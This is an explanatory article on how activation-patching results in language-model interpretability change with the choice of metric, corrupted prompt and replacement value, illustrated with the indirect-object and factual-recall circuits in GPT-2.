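# Sensitivity analysis for activation patching: how results change with the metric, the prompts and the direction of the patch

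## What does activation patching measure, and which choices does it leave open?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and copies them into a run on a different input. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that the behaviour depends on. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms a person can follow. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though they sometimes use these names for only one variant.

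Activation patching derives from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied that method to language models in a study of gender bias, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Whoever runs activation patching has to choose which inputs to contrast, which activations to copy, which run receives them and how to score the outcome. A sensitivity analysis repeats the experiment with other reasonable choices and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

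### Inside a language model

Nearly all of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates that vector. The vectors at one token position are called the residual stream. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), whose browser tool *PatchLens* lets non-experts run patching experiments, describe it as the model's running state for that token.

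Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers write to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between token positions, and each head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the stream, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of that layer's heads and MLP.

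After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits shows how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

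### One experiment, step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two landmarks. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a particular MLP layer helps the model recall a landmark's location.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and favours "Paris". The experimenter stores the activations.
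2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and favours "Rome". The experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP layer, the experimenter overwrites that layer's activation with the one from the clean run. The model then carries on as usual, and all later layers work from the altered value.

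If "Paris" gains relative to "Rome" in the third run, the MLP layer carried information about which landmark the prompt names. A part that deals with what the two prompts have in common (both are English, both ask for a location) produces much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes little. Patching therefore detects parts that handle the difference between the prompts and misses parts that the behaviour needs equally in both. The two prompts should also split into the same number of tokens, so that activations can be swapped between matching positions.

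The experimenter usually repeats the third run for every layer, every head or every token position, and plots the results as a heat map with one cell per component (a component being any part of the model that one can patch). The colour of a cell shows the patching effect, which is the change that the patch causes in some chosen metric. A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To make effects comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda divide by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

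normalised effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run, 4 in the clean run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap. A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. A patch may also overshoot the clean behaviour, which gives a value above 1, or push the model the opposite way, which gives a value below 0 (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The ratio becomes erratic when the two prompts produce nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator approaches zero.

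The formula is still used. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, computes the same ratio for each layer and token position.

### Two test cases: indirect objects and facts

Much of the evidence on sensitivity comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates and studied how the model completes them. It clearly favoured the right name, whose logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's across 100,000 examples.

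A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model does something similar using a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, five of which come up repeatedly in later work. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

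| Class of head | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | the last token | the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
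| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | the last token | "Mary" | copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | the last token | "Mary" | lower the score of the name they attend to |

Of the other two classes, previous-token heads supply input the induction heads need, and backup name movers take over the copying when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. Wang and colleagues speculated that a model might contain negative name movers because they hedge its predictions, which would limit the loss from a confident mistake.

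Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier circuit work.

Factual recall became the other standard case through causal tracing, the version of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they didn't swap in a second landmark as in the experiment above. They kept the same words and added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times the ordinary variation of such vectors, so that the model could hardly tell which building the prompt was about. Then they restored one clean activation at a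 time and measured the probability of "Seattle". The total effect is the probability in the clean run minus the probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of an activation is the probability after restoring it minus the probability in the corrupted run. They averaged both over 1,000 factual statements. Without a second landmark, there is no natural wrong answer like "Rome", so someone has to pick one to compute a logit difference.

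### The open choices

The landmark experiment and causal tracing are both activation patching, but they use different corrupted inputs and metrics. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) treat patching as a form of ablation, which means removing a component's information by overwriting its activation. They describe any ablation experiment by six choices, which are the first six rows below. They also mention the metric, which is a seventh choice, and the prompts are an eighth.

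| Choice | What the experimenter decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | how finely to divide the model | layers; heads and MLPs; neurons; learned features |
| Component type | how much of a part's influence to overwrite | node; edge; branch |
| Replacement value | what to write in place of the original activation | zeros; a mean; noise; an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | where in the prompt to intervene | all positions; selected positions |
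| Direction | whether the patch removes the clean signal or restores it | corrupted into clean; clean into corrupted |
| Set | which side of a proposed circuit to overwrite | the circuit; everything outside it |
| Metric | how to score the output | logit difference; probability; KL divergence; accuracy |
| Prompts | which clean and corrupted inputs to contrast | another subject; swapped names; unrelated names |

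The patched component can be a node, an edge or a branch. Patching a node, such as an attention head, replaces its whole output for every later part of the model. Patching an edge changes only what one later part receives from that head, and the others still receive the original output. A branch is a complete path from input to output. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes experiments on them impractical. Patching edges or branches can distinguish cases that look identical at the level of nodes. For example, one head may affect the output through a second head, or it may affect the output directly while the second only amplifies the signal.

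The direction of the patch and the set of components patched combine to give four tests of a circuit. On a clean prompt, patching corrupted activations into the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and patching them everywhere else should leave it intact. On a corrupted prompt, patching clean activations into the circuit should restore the behaviour, and patching them everywhere else should leave the model's performance unchanged.

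Metrics differ in how much of the output they use. The probability of "Paris" depends on every token's logit, whereas the logit difference compares only two tokens. KL divergence measures how far the model's full set of probabilities is from that of the clean run. With this metric, the patching effect is the amount by which a patch reduces the divergence.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching between the first phrase and its Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. The IOI task offers a similar choice. Wang and colleagues contrasted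 each sentence with one that contains three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no right answer. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which leaves a valid IOI sentence whose answer is now "John".

A specification is one complete set of choices. Even two options for each of the eight choices would give 256 specifications, though not every combination makes sense. Published studies differ in the specifications they use.

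### Two meanings of "direction"

The word "direction" has a second meaning in this field, unrelated to the row in the table. The patching direction specifies which run the activations are copied into. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as in the landmark experiment, and noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. The two are used to answer different questions.

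An activation-space direction is a vector. An activation may consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and an experimenter who suspects that one line through that space encodes the landmark can patch along that line alone. If *v* is a vector of length one pointing along the line, the patched activation is

*a* + ((*a*′ − *a*) · *v*) *v*

where *a* is the activation already in the run and *a*′ the one from the other prompt. Take activations of only two numbers, with *a* = (1, 5), *a*′ = (4, 9) and *v* = (1, 0). The result is (4, 5): the first number comes from the other prompt and the second stays put. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examine interventions of this type, including those that patch several such directions together as a subspace. Their purpose is usually twofold, to change the model's behaviour and to show that the chosen subspace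 holds the feature responsible.

### Exploring and confirming

How much a choice matters depends on what the experiment is for. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses. In exploratory patching, the experimenter does not yet have a circuit in mind and sweeps through the components, patching one at a time to see which might be involved. They suggest starting coarsely, with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLPs, and finally to the connections between them.

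Confirmatory patching tests a proposed circuit as a whole, typically by overwriting many components at once. For example, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their 26 heads with averages and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Such a test measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The result is closer to a yes or a no than to the ranking of components that exploratory patching produces. It changes if the circuit passes under one specification and fails under another, whereas a ranking changes if different components come out on top.

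### What a sensitivity analysis asks

Sensitivity analysis is much older than activation patching. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a check on how far results depend on methods, models and assumptions, and calls a conclusion robust if it stays similar when these change.

*Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) sets three conditions for a repeat with altered settings to count as a sensitivity analysis. It must address the same question as the first analysis, it must in principle be able to give a different result, and there must be real doubt about which of the two to believe. The paper illustrates the first condition with a trial that invited men to an ultrasound scan, which a fifth of them declined. The effect of the invitation and the effect of the scan on men who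 would attend are separate questions, so different answers are no reason to doubt either.

The conditions carry over to patching without much strain:

- Contrasting the Colosseum prompt first with another landmark and then with its Italian version changes the question. A disagreement between the two heat maps would be no sign of instability.
- Scoring an experiment once by the difference in logits and once by the difference in log-probabilities can never produce a disagreement. A log-probability is the logit minus a quantity that all tokens share, and the subtraction cancels it.
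- If a supposedly corrupted prompt leaves the model still answering "Paris", there is nothing for a patch to restore. No one would believe that experiment over one in which the corruption worked, and it should not count as a check.

All the cells in a single heat map share one metric, one set of prompts, one replacement value and one patching direction. Comparing them shows how components differ under those choices, but not how the results would change under others. Averaging over many prompts does not by itself show whether effects are consistent across prompts, because the same average can come from effects that agree or from effects that cancel out.

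Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's score as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component, because the score depends on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt paired with it. A heat map or circuit computed from one dataset is therefore a point estimate, a single best guess without a margin of error. They distinguish two ways to find that margin. Drawing a new sample of prompts and repeating the analysis shows how much the result varies by chance. Keeping the prompts and changing the method, for instance the replacement value or the rule for combining scores across prompts, shows how much the result depends on the experimenter's choices.

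## Does the result change with the metric?

Scoring the same patched runs with different metrics can change which heads or which word in the prompt seem important. The metric is also the easiest choice to vary, because the experimenter can compute every score from one set of stored outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the metric to matter most in exploratory patching, where the experimenter gives components partial credit for small effects. They expect all metrics to agree in a confirmatory test of a whole circuit. The evidence supports the first expectation more strongly than the second.

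### What each metric responds to

The logit difference suits the way a transformer works because each head and MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream, more or less regardless of what the others have added. Their effects on the logits add up only approximately, because the model rescales the stream before it computes the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In an IOI sentence, that component raises the logit difference by 1, whether the model was already sure of "Mary" or undecided.

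Taking the logit difference also cancels any effect that the two answers share. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model produce a name but doesn't favour "Mary" over "John", so it leaves the logit difference unchanged. The head would look like part of the IOI circuit if we measured only the probability of "Mary". Someone who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all would be right to include it, so the choice of metric depends on whether the question is why the model outputs a name or why it prefers "Mary" to "John".

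When the metric is probability or log-probability, the size of an effect depends on the probability the model initially gives the right answer. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and leaves every other logit unchanged. The odds of that answer (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) rise by a factor of *e*², about 7.4.

| Starting probability | Probability afterwards | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
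|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | +6 points | +1.94 | +2 |
| 50% | 88% | +38 points | +0.57 | +2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 points | +0.01 | +2 |

The component does the same thing in each row, but measured by probability it looks more than six times as important in the second row as in the first. Log-probability follows the logit closely while the right answer is unlikely, then flattens as the answer becomes certain. It also rises when a patch lowers the logits of the other leading candidates, so the score alone does not show whether the patch did that or raised the logit of the right answer.

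Accuracy and rank change only when the right answer's logit passes another token's. Suppose ten heads each add 0.5 to the logit difference. If the difference must rise by 3 for the answer to switch from "Rome" to "Paris", restoring any one head leaves accuracy at zero. If it must rise by only 0.3, restoring any one head raises accuracy to 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for exploratory work but allow accuracy for confirmatory work, where the experimenter may care specifically about whether the model answers correctly.

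An accuracy score needs a baseline. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, which is what guessing would give. When they used activations from an athlete in another sport instead, accuracy was 0%, because the patch supplied a wrong answer.

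Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer changes sharply near layer 15 and very little elsewhere. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponds to a large rise in probability, and log-probability levels off after that layer. A reader who saw only one of these curves could easily misidentify the decisive layer.

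### Which word carries the fact

Meng and colleagues argued that GPT models recall a fact mainly while processing the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda tested how much that conclusion depends on the metric, using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. At every token position, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

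| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a replaced subject, the last token seems over four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only about a fifth more important by logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens matter more than the last one by logit difference. The choice between noise and replacement also has a large effect, but within each row the last-to-middle ratio by probability is more than twice the ratio by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency when they patched three or ten layers at a time, and again in GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters.

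This is likely because probability does not rise linearly with the logit. If the right answer starts at a probability of 1%, adding 2 to its logit raises that probability by 6 percentage points, but adding 4 raises it by about 34. A position with twice the effect on the logit then has nearly six times the effect on probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability makes patching plots "overly sharp" in this way.

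Logits are closer to what the MLP layers contribute, so the ratios in the last column are the better measure of how much each position contributes relative to the others. They support a much weaker version of the claim, that the last token contributes somewhat more than the middle ones when the subject is replaced but not when noise is added.

### Why probability hides some negative heads

In the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored the clean output of one head at a time, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They detected both negative heads when they measured logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured probability.

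In the corrupted run, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative head can lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the detection threshold at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. A head therefore has to remove at least 90% of the probability of "Mary" to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was not detected, although it removed nearly three quarters of that probability.

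Two variations confirm the explanation. With Gaussian noise, the corrupted probability was 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and both heads showed up when measured by probability. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the heads showed up by logit difference but not by probability. Probability is therefore less useful for finding components that work against the right answer when the corruption has already made that answer very unlikely.

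The gap between metrics also appears in components other than negative heads. Zhang and Nanda also list the components they detected in two other tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. All the results below come from replacing tokens rather than adding noise.

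| Task | By logit difference | By probability | By KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" replaced | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | the same without 11.10 | the same as by logit difference |
| IOI, first "John" and "Mary" replaced | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; negative: 10.7 |
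| Docstring, last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

In each row, every head in the probability column also appears in the logit-difference column. The probability column is missing one of the seven logit-difference heads in the first row and four of the five in the second. The metric therefore matters more for some prompts than for others, which is a reason to vary several choices together, as *Explanation Multiplicity* does.

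Docstring heads 3.0 and 3.6 are listed under all three metrics. They also tend to have the largest effects, and earlier work on that model found that they copy the argument name to the output. Strong effects like these remain when the metric changes, but whether heads with weaker effects are listed depends on the threshold.

### What KL divergence gains and loses

Negative heads also make it harder to evaluate a finished circuit. A circuit that leaves out all the negative heads and half of the positive ones can recover the full logit difference, because the two omissions cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Conmy and colleagues had proposed KL divergence as a remedy in 2023, since it penalizes any departure from the full model's output, whether the circuit performs worse or better than the model.

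Measuring divergence from the clean run can hide the direction of an effect. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens might have a logit difference of 4 in the clean run. Knocking out a name mover lowers the difference to 3, and knocking out a negative head raises it to 5. The divergence from the clean run is about 0.012 for the name mover and 0.007 for the negative head. Both values are positive, so they don't show which head helped and which hurt.

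KL divergence also responds to changes unrelated to the task. A patch may shift probability from names to words such as "the" or "her" without changing the relative probabilities of "Mary" and "John". The divergence then grows, even though the IOI mechanism works as before.

KL divergence does not reliably reveal negative heads either. In the table above, it detected both heads in the first IOI experiment and neither in the second. The floor that hides 11.10 cannot explain the misses in the second, because KL divergence uses the logarithm of each probability, which has no lower limit. In the greater-than task, however, Zhang and Nanda detected 10.7 as a negative head only with KL divergence.

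KL divergence can also fail numerically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values for Pythia-160M, a small research model. In theory, every token has a probability above zero, but the computer rounds very small probabilities to exactly zero, and the divergence then becomes infinite. The paper's main results therefore use differences in logits or probabilities. Where KL divergence did work, the conclusions were qualitatively the same.

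### When the logit difference rises for the wrong reason

Logit difference has the opposite weakness. It rises just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises. Suppose that in the corrupted run the model gives "Rome" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 0.5%. A patch that merely disrupts the model might cut "Rome" to 6%, leave "Paris" at 0.5% and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. If the clean run gives "Paris" 60% and "Rome" 0.5%, the normalised effect is 0.24. The heat map would then show the patch closing about a quarter of the gap, although "Paris" is no more likely than before.

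A patch that erases every preference the model has brings the logit difference to zero. If the two prompts are mirror images, zero is exactly halfway between their logit differences, so the patch scores 0.5 through damage alone. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this failure especially worrying in corrupted runs, because the model usually starts out confident in the wrong answer, and losing that confidence changes the logit difference a lot.

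A fall in the wrong answer's logit can also be the real mechanism. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which studies multiple-choice questions with four options, points out that some components support the right option by lowering the others. Its main score is the change in the right option's logit minus the change in the average logit of all four. If the three wrong options' logits each fall by 2 and the right one's doesn't change, the average falls by 1.5 and the score is 1.5. An experimenter who looked only at the right option's logit would miss this effect. The study also records whether the right option ranks first.

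The two cases differ in how many tokens they affect. A component that suppresses wrong answers lowers only those answers, while a disruptive patch lowers any token to which the model had given high probability. The logit difference between two tokens can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

### The order of averaging

Averaging over prompts can change the conclusion about a circuit. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and these become 3 and 1 when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

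- Averaging first gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 4/4.5, so the circuit recovers 89%.
- Dividing first gives 75% for one prompt and 200% for the other, so the circuit recovers 137.5% on average.

The circuit falls a little short of the full model's logit difference by the ratio of means, but exceeds it by more than a third by the mean of ratios. The ratio of means averages the two percentages, weighting each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. The mean of ratios counts both equally, and its result depends heavily on prompts where the full model had almost no preference, because their denominators are small.

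Miller and colleagues found this effect in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged first and reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the same kind of ablation but took the percentage for each prompt before averaging, and got substantially higher figures, partly because of extreme scores on single prompts. Both procedures are defensible. The ratio of means measures how much of the model's total preference the circuit accounts for, and the mean of ratios measures how well the circuit does on a typical prompt, as long as no denominator is close to zero.

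Small denominators distort other metrics too. For arithmetic problems in GPT-J, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan devised a score that divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, then averages the result with a similar term for the wrong answer. In the first term, going from 0.001 to 0.05 counts as 49, while going from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as 4. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing its numbers and used this score, they saw an extremely pronounced peak in the MLP layers. They traced it to the right answer's tiny probability in the corrupted run, because dividing by it magnifies every difference between layers.

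### Performance recovered or distance from the full model

Whether a recovery of 137.5% is good or bad depends on what the circuit is for. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has separate measures for two things researchers mean by faithfulness. One is that the circuit performs the task well, and the other is that it reproduces the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

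Both measures start from a faithfulness score *f*, which is 1 when the circuit matches the full model on the chosen metric. A circuit-discovery method produces a series of circuits *C_k*, where *k* is the size of the circuit as a fraction of the model. Plotting *f* against *k* gives a curve, and the benchmark measures areas on that plot:

- the integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C_k*) d*k*, the area under the curve, where higher is better;
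- the integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C_k*)| d*k*, the area between the curve and 1, where zero is best.

Suppose one method finds circuits with *f* = 1.4 over half the range of sizes and *f* = 1 over the rest, which gives a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. Another method has *f* = 0.8 over half the range and 1 over the rest, which gives a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first method is better by CPR and the second is better by CMD, even though both metrics are computed from the same two curves.

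*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both measures. It recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

However, CMD can still penalize a method for correctly identifying a strongly negative component, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. The method may include the component in the circuit because its absolute score is large, which lowers *f* and raises CMD.

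These results qualify Heimersheim and Nanda's expectation that metrics should agree on confirmatory tests. Metrics may well agree when a circuit closely matches the full model on every prompt, but if the circuit overshoots the model or matches it only on average, whether it passes depends on the metric.

### What newer studies add

Logit difference has become the usual metric. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes both the recovery of logit difference and its normalisation as standard, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the familiar reasons for preferring it. In its summary of the IOI evidence, the second paper reports that different pairings of method and metric reveal different subsets of the heads, and that none recovers the full circuit.

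*Weight Patching* (2026), which looks for the components that control how Llama-3.1-8B follows instructions, found that the choice of metric made little difference. The study usually measures how similar a vector inside the model becomes to a reference vector. When it repeated the analysis with KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, the 20 highest-ranked heads and the 200 highest-ranked neurons were nearly the same. Because one metric measures the model's internal state and the other its output, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar metrics would be. Still, the check covers only one kind of behaviour, and it doesn't compare logit difference with probability, the two metrics that diverged in GPT-2.

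Circuits for a single prompt may be harder to score. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the components behind a model's answer to one query, lists unstable existing evaluation metrics among its main technical obstacles. A score from one prompt can't be averaged with others, so a small denominator can dominate the result.

### Telling an artefact from an effect

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping one large table with a row for every patch and a column for every metric. Agreement between the columns is stronger evidence than any single score, and where they disagree, the two authors trust the logit difference most. A few further checks help to explain a disagreement:

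- If a peak appears by probability, plot the same patches by logit difference. A peak that nearly vanishes there owes its height to the curve of probability.
- If no negative components turn up, compare the corrupted probability of the right answer with the detection threshold. With a corrupted probability of 0.03, a threshold of −0.04 would make it impossible to detect any.
- If the logit difference rises, look at the log-probabilities of the two answers separately. Raw logits are less reliable for this, since a patch can shift them all together. If only the wrong answer has moved, check whether the model's other confident guesses fell too.
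- If accuracy jumps, look at the logit difference before and after. A move from −0.1 to 0.1 flips the answer but is a small effect.
- If KL divergence is large, find the tokens responsible. The divergence is a sum with one term per token, so the experimenter can see whether the competing answers account for it or some unrelated part of the vocabulary does.
- If a circuit recovers more than 100%, compute the average in both orders and inspect the prompts with the smallest denominators. An overshoot that disappears without them comes from the division. One that remains may mean that the circuit lacks negative components.

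## Does the result change with what replaces the original activation?

Changing the replacement can multiply the height of a peak, change which heads rank highest, or make a circuit that looked nearly optimal look poor. Some of these changes occur because the new replacement removes different information, so the experiment tests something different. Others occur because the replacement puts the model into a state it never enters on ordinary text, so the output partly reflects damage caused by the replacement.

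### What the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so corrupting a sentence in different ways can reveal different things. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with several corruptions of one IOI sentence.

The clean sentence in their example is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table lists the three names in each corrupted version in order.

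| Change | Names | Right answer | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Alice, Bob, Alice | Bob | where the model represents the names themselves |
| Swapped roles | John, Mary, Mary | John | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Names swapped throughout | Mary, John, Mary | John | the identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| No repeated name | John, Mary, Alice | none | how the model registers that a name occurs twice |

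Suppose one head encodes "the answer is Mary" and another encodes "the answer is the second name". Swapping the names' roles changes both heads' outputs, because the answer becomes "John", the first name. If the names instead trade places throughout the prompt, the answer is also "John", but it remains the second name. The position head's output is then the same in both runs, so patching it does nothing. Both corruptions are needed to tell the two heads apart.

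Swapping only the first two names, to give "Mary and John ... John", would isolate position, but the answer would still be "Mary". The denominator of the normalised effect would then be close to zero, so the experimenter would have to use the raw change in logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploratory patching, since these narrow down what each component tracks. For a confirmatory test, they recommend prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit should handle, for example by replacing all three names with "Alice", "Bob" and "Charlie". The multiple-choice study *When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses two corruptions, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

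### Which name to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda found that which token they corrupted largely determined whether patching found the name movers, the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They first corrupted only the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding Gaussian noise to its vector. With every metric they used, they missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0, and with noise they sometimes missed 9.9 too.

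They then corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" but left the second "John" unchanged. They tested two kinds of corruption with three metrics each, which made six versions of the experiment. Five versions detected all three name movers, and the sixth, token replacement scored by probability, detected only head 9.9. None of the six detected any S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from "John". All the versions that corrupted the second "John" had found at least two of the four.

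Zhang and Nanda suggest that each corruption traces different information. Changing the second "John" alters which of the two names is the answer, while changing the first two names alters the names themselves but keeps their positions. This explanation fits the known structure of the circuit, in which S-inhibition heads steer attention but don't copy names. After the experimenter replaces "Mary", restoring such a head can still redirect attention, but the sentence has no "Mary" to copy. A name mover's clean output already carries "Mary", so restoring it still works.

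Both sets of heads are part of the mechanism, so an experimenter who corrupted only one of these tokens would describe only half of it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend trying several tokens wherever the task allows it.

### Gaussian noise or a real prompt

Because causal tracing uses noise, the experimenter doesn't need to find a second prompt of the same length. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on their 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together, and this difference appeared whether they measured probability or logit difference.

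The evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle layers therefore looks much stronger with noise. But noise does not always give the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, token replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda explicitly avoid calling the results from noise illusory or overly inflated.

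The two methods can also pick out different heads. The table compares the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected by logit difference.

| Task | With both methods | Only with replacement | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" corrupted | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Greater-than | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 8.11 | 0.9, 8.10; negative: 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |
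| Docstring, last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 3.7; four negative heads |

In the IOI task, noise and replacement detect almost the same heads, and the extra head found with noise is a genuine duplicate-token head. Noise seems to do worse in the greater-than task. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had identified heads 6.9 and 8.11 as part of that circuit. Noise missed both when measured by logit difference, and added five heads that replacement did not detect.

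### Does noise break the model?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model off distribution, meaning its layers receive inputs unlike any from training. They offer three observations from the IOI task as evidence, which they call tentative.

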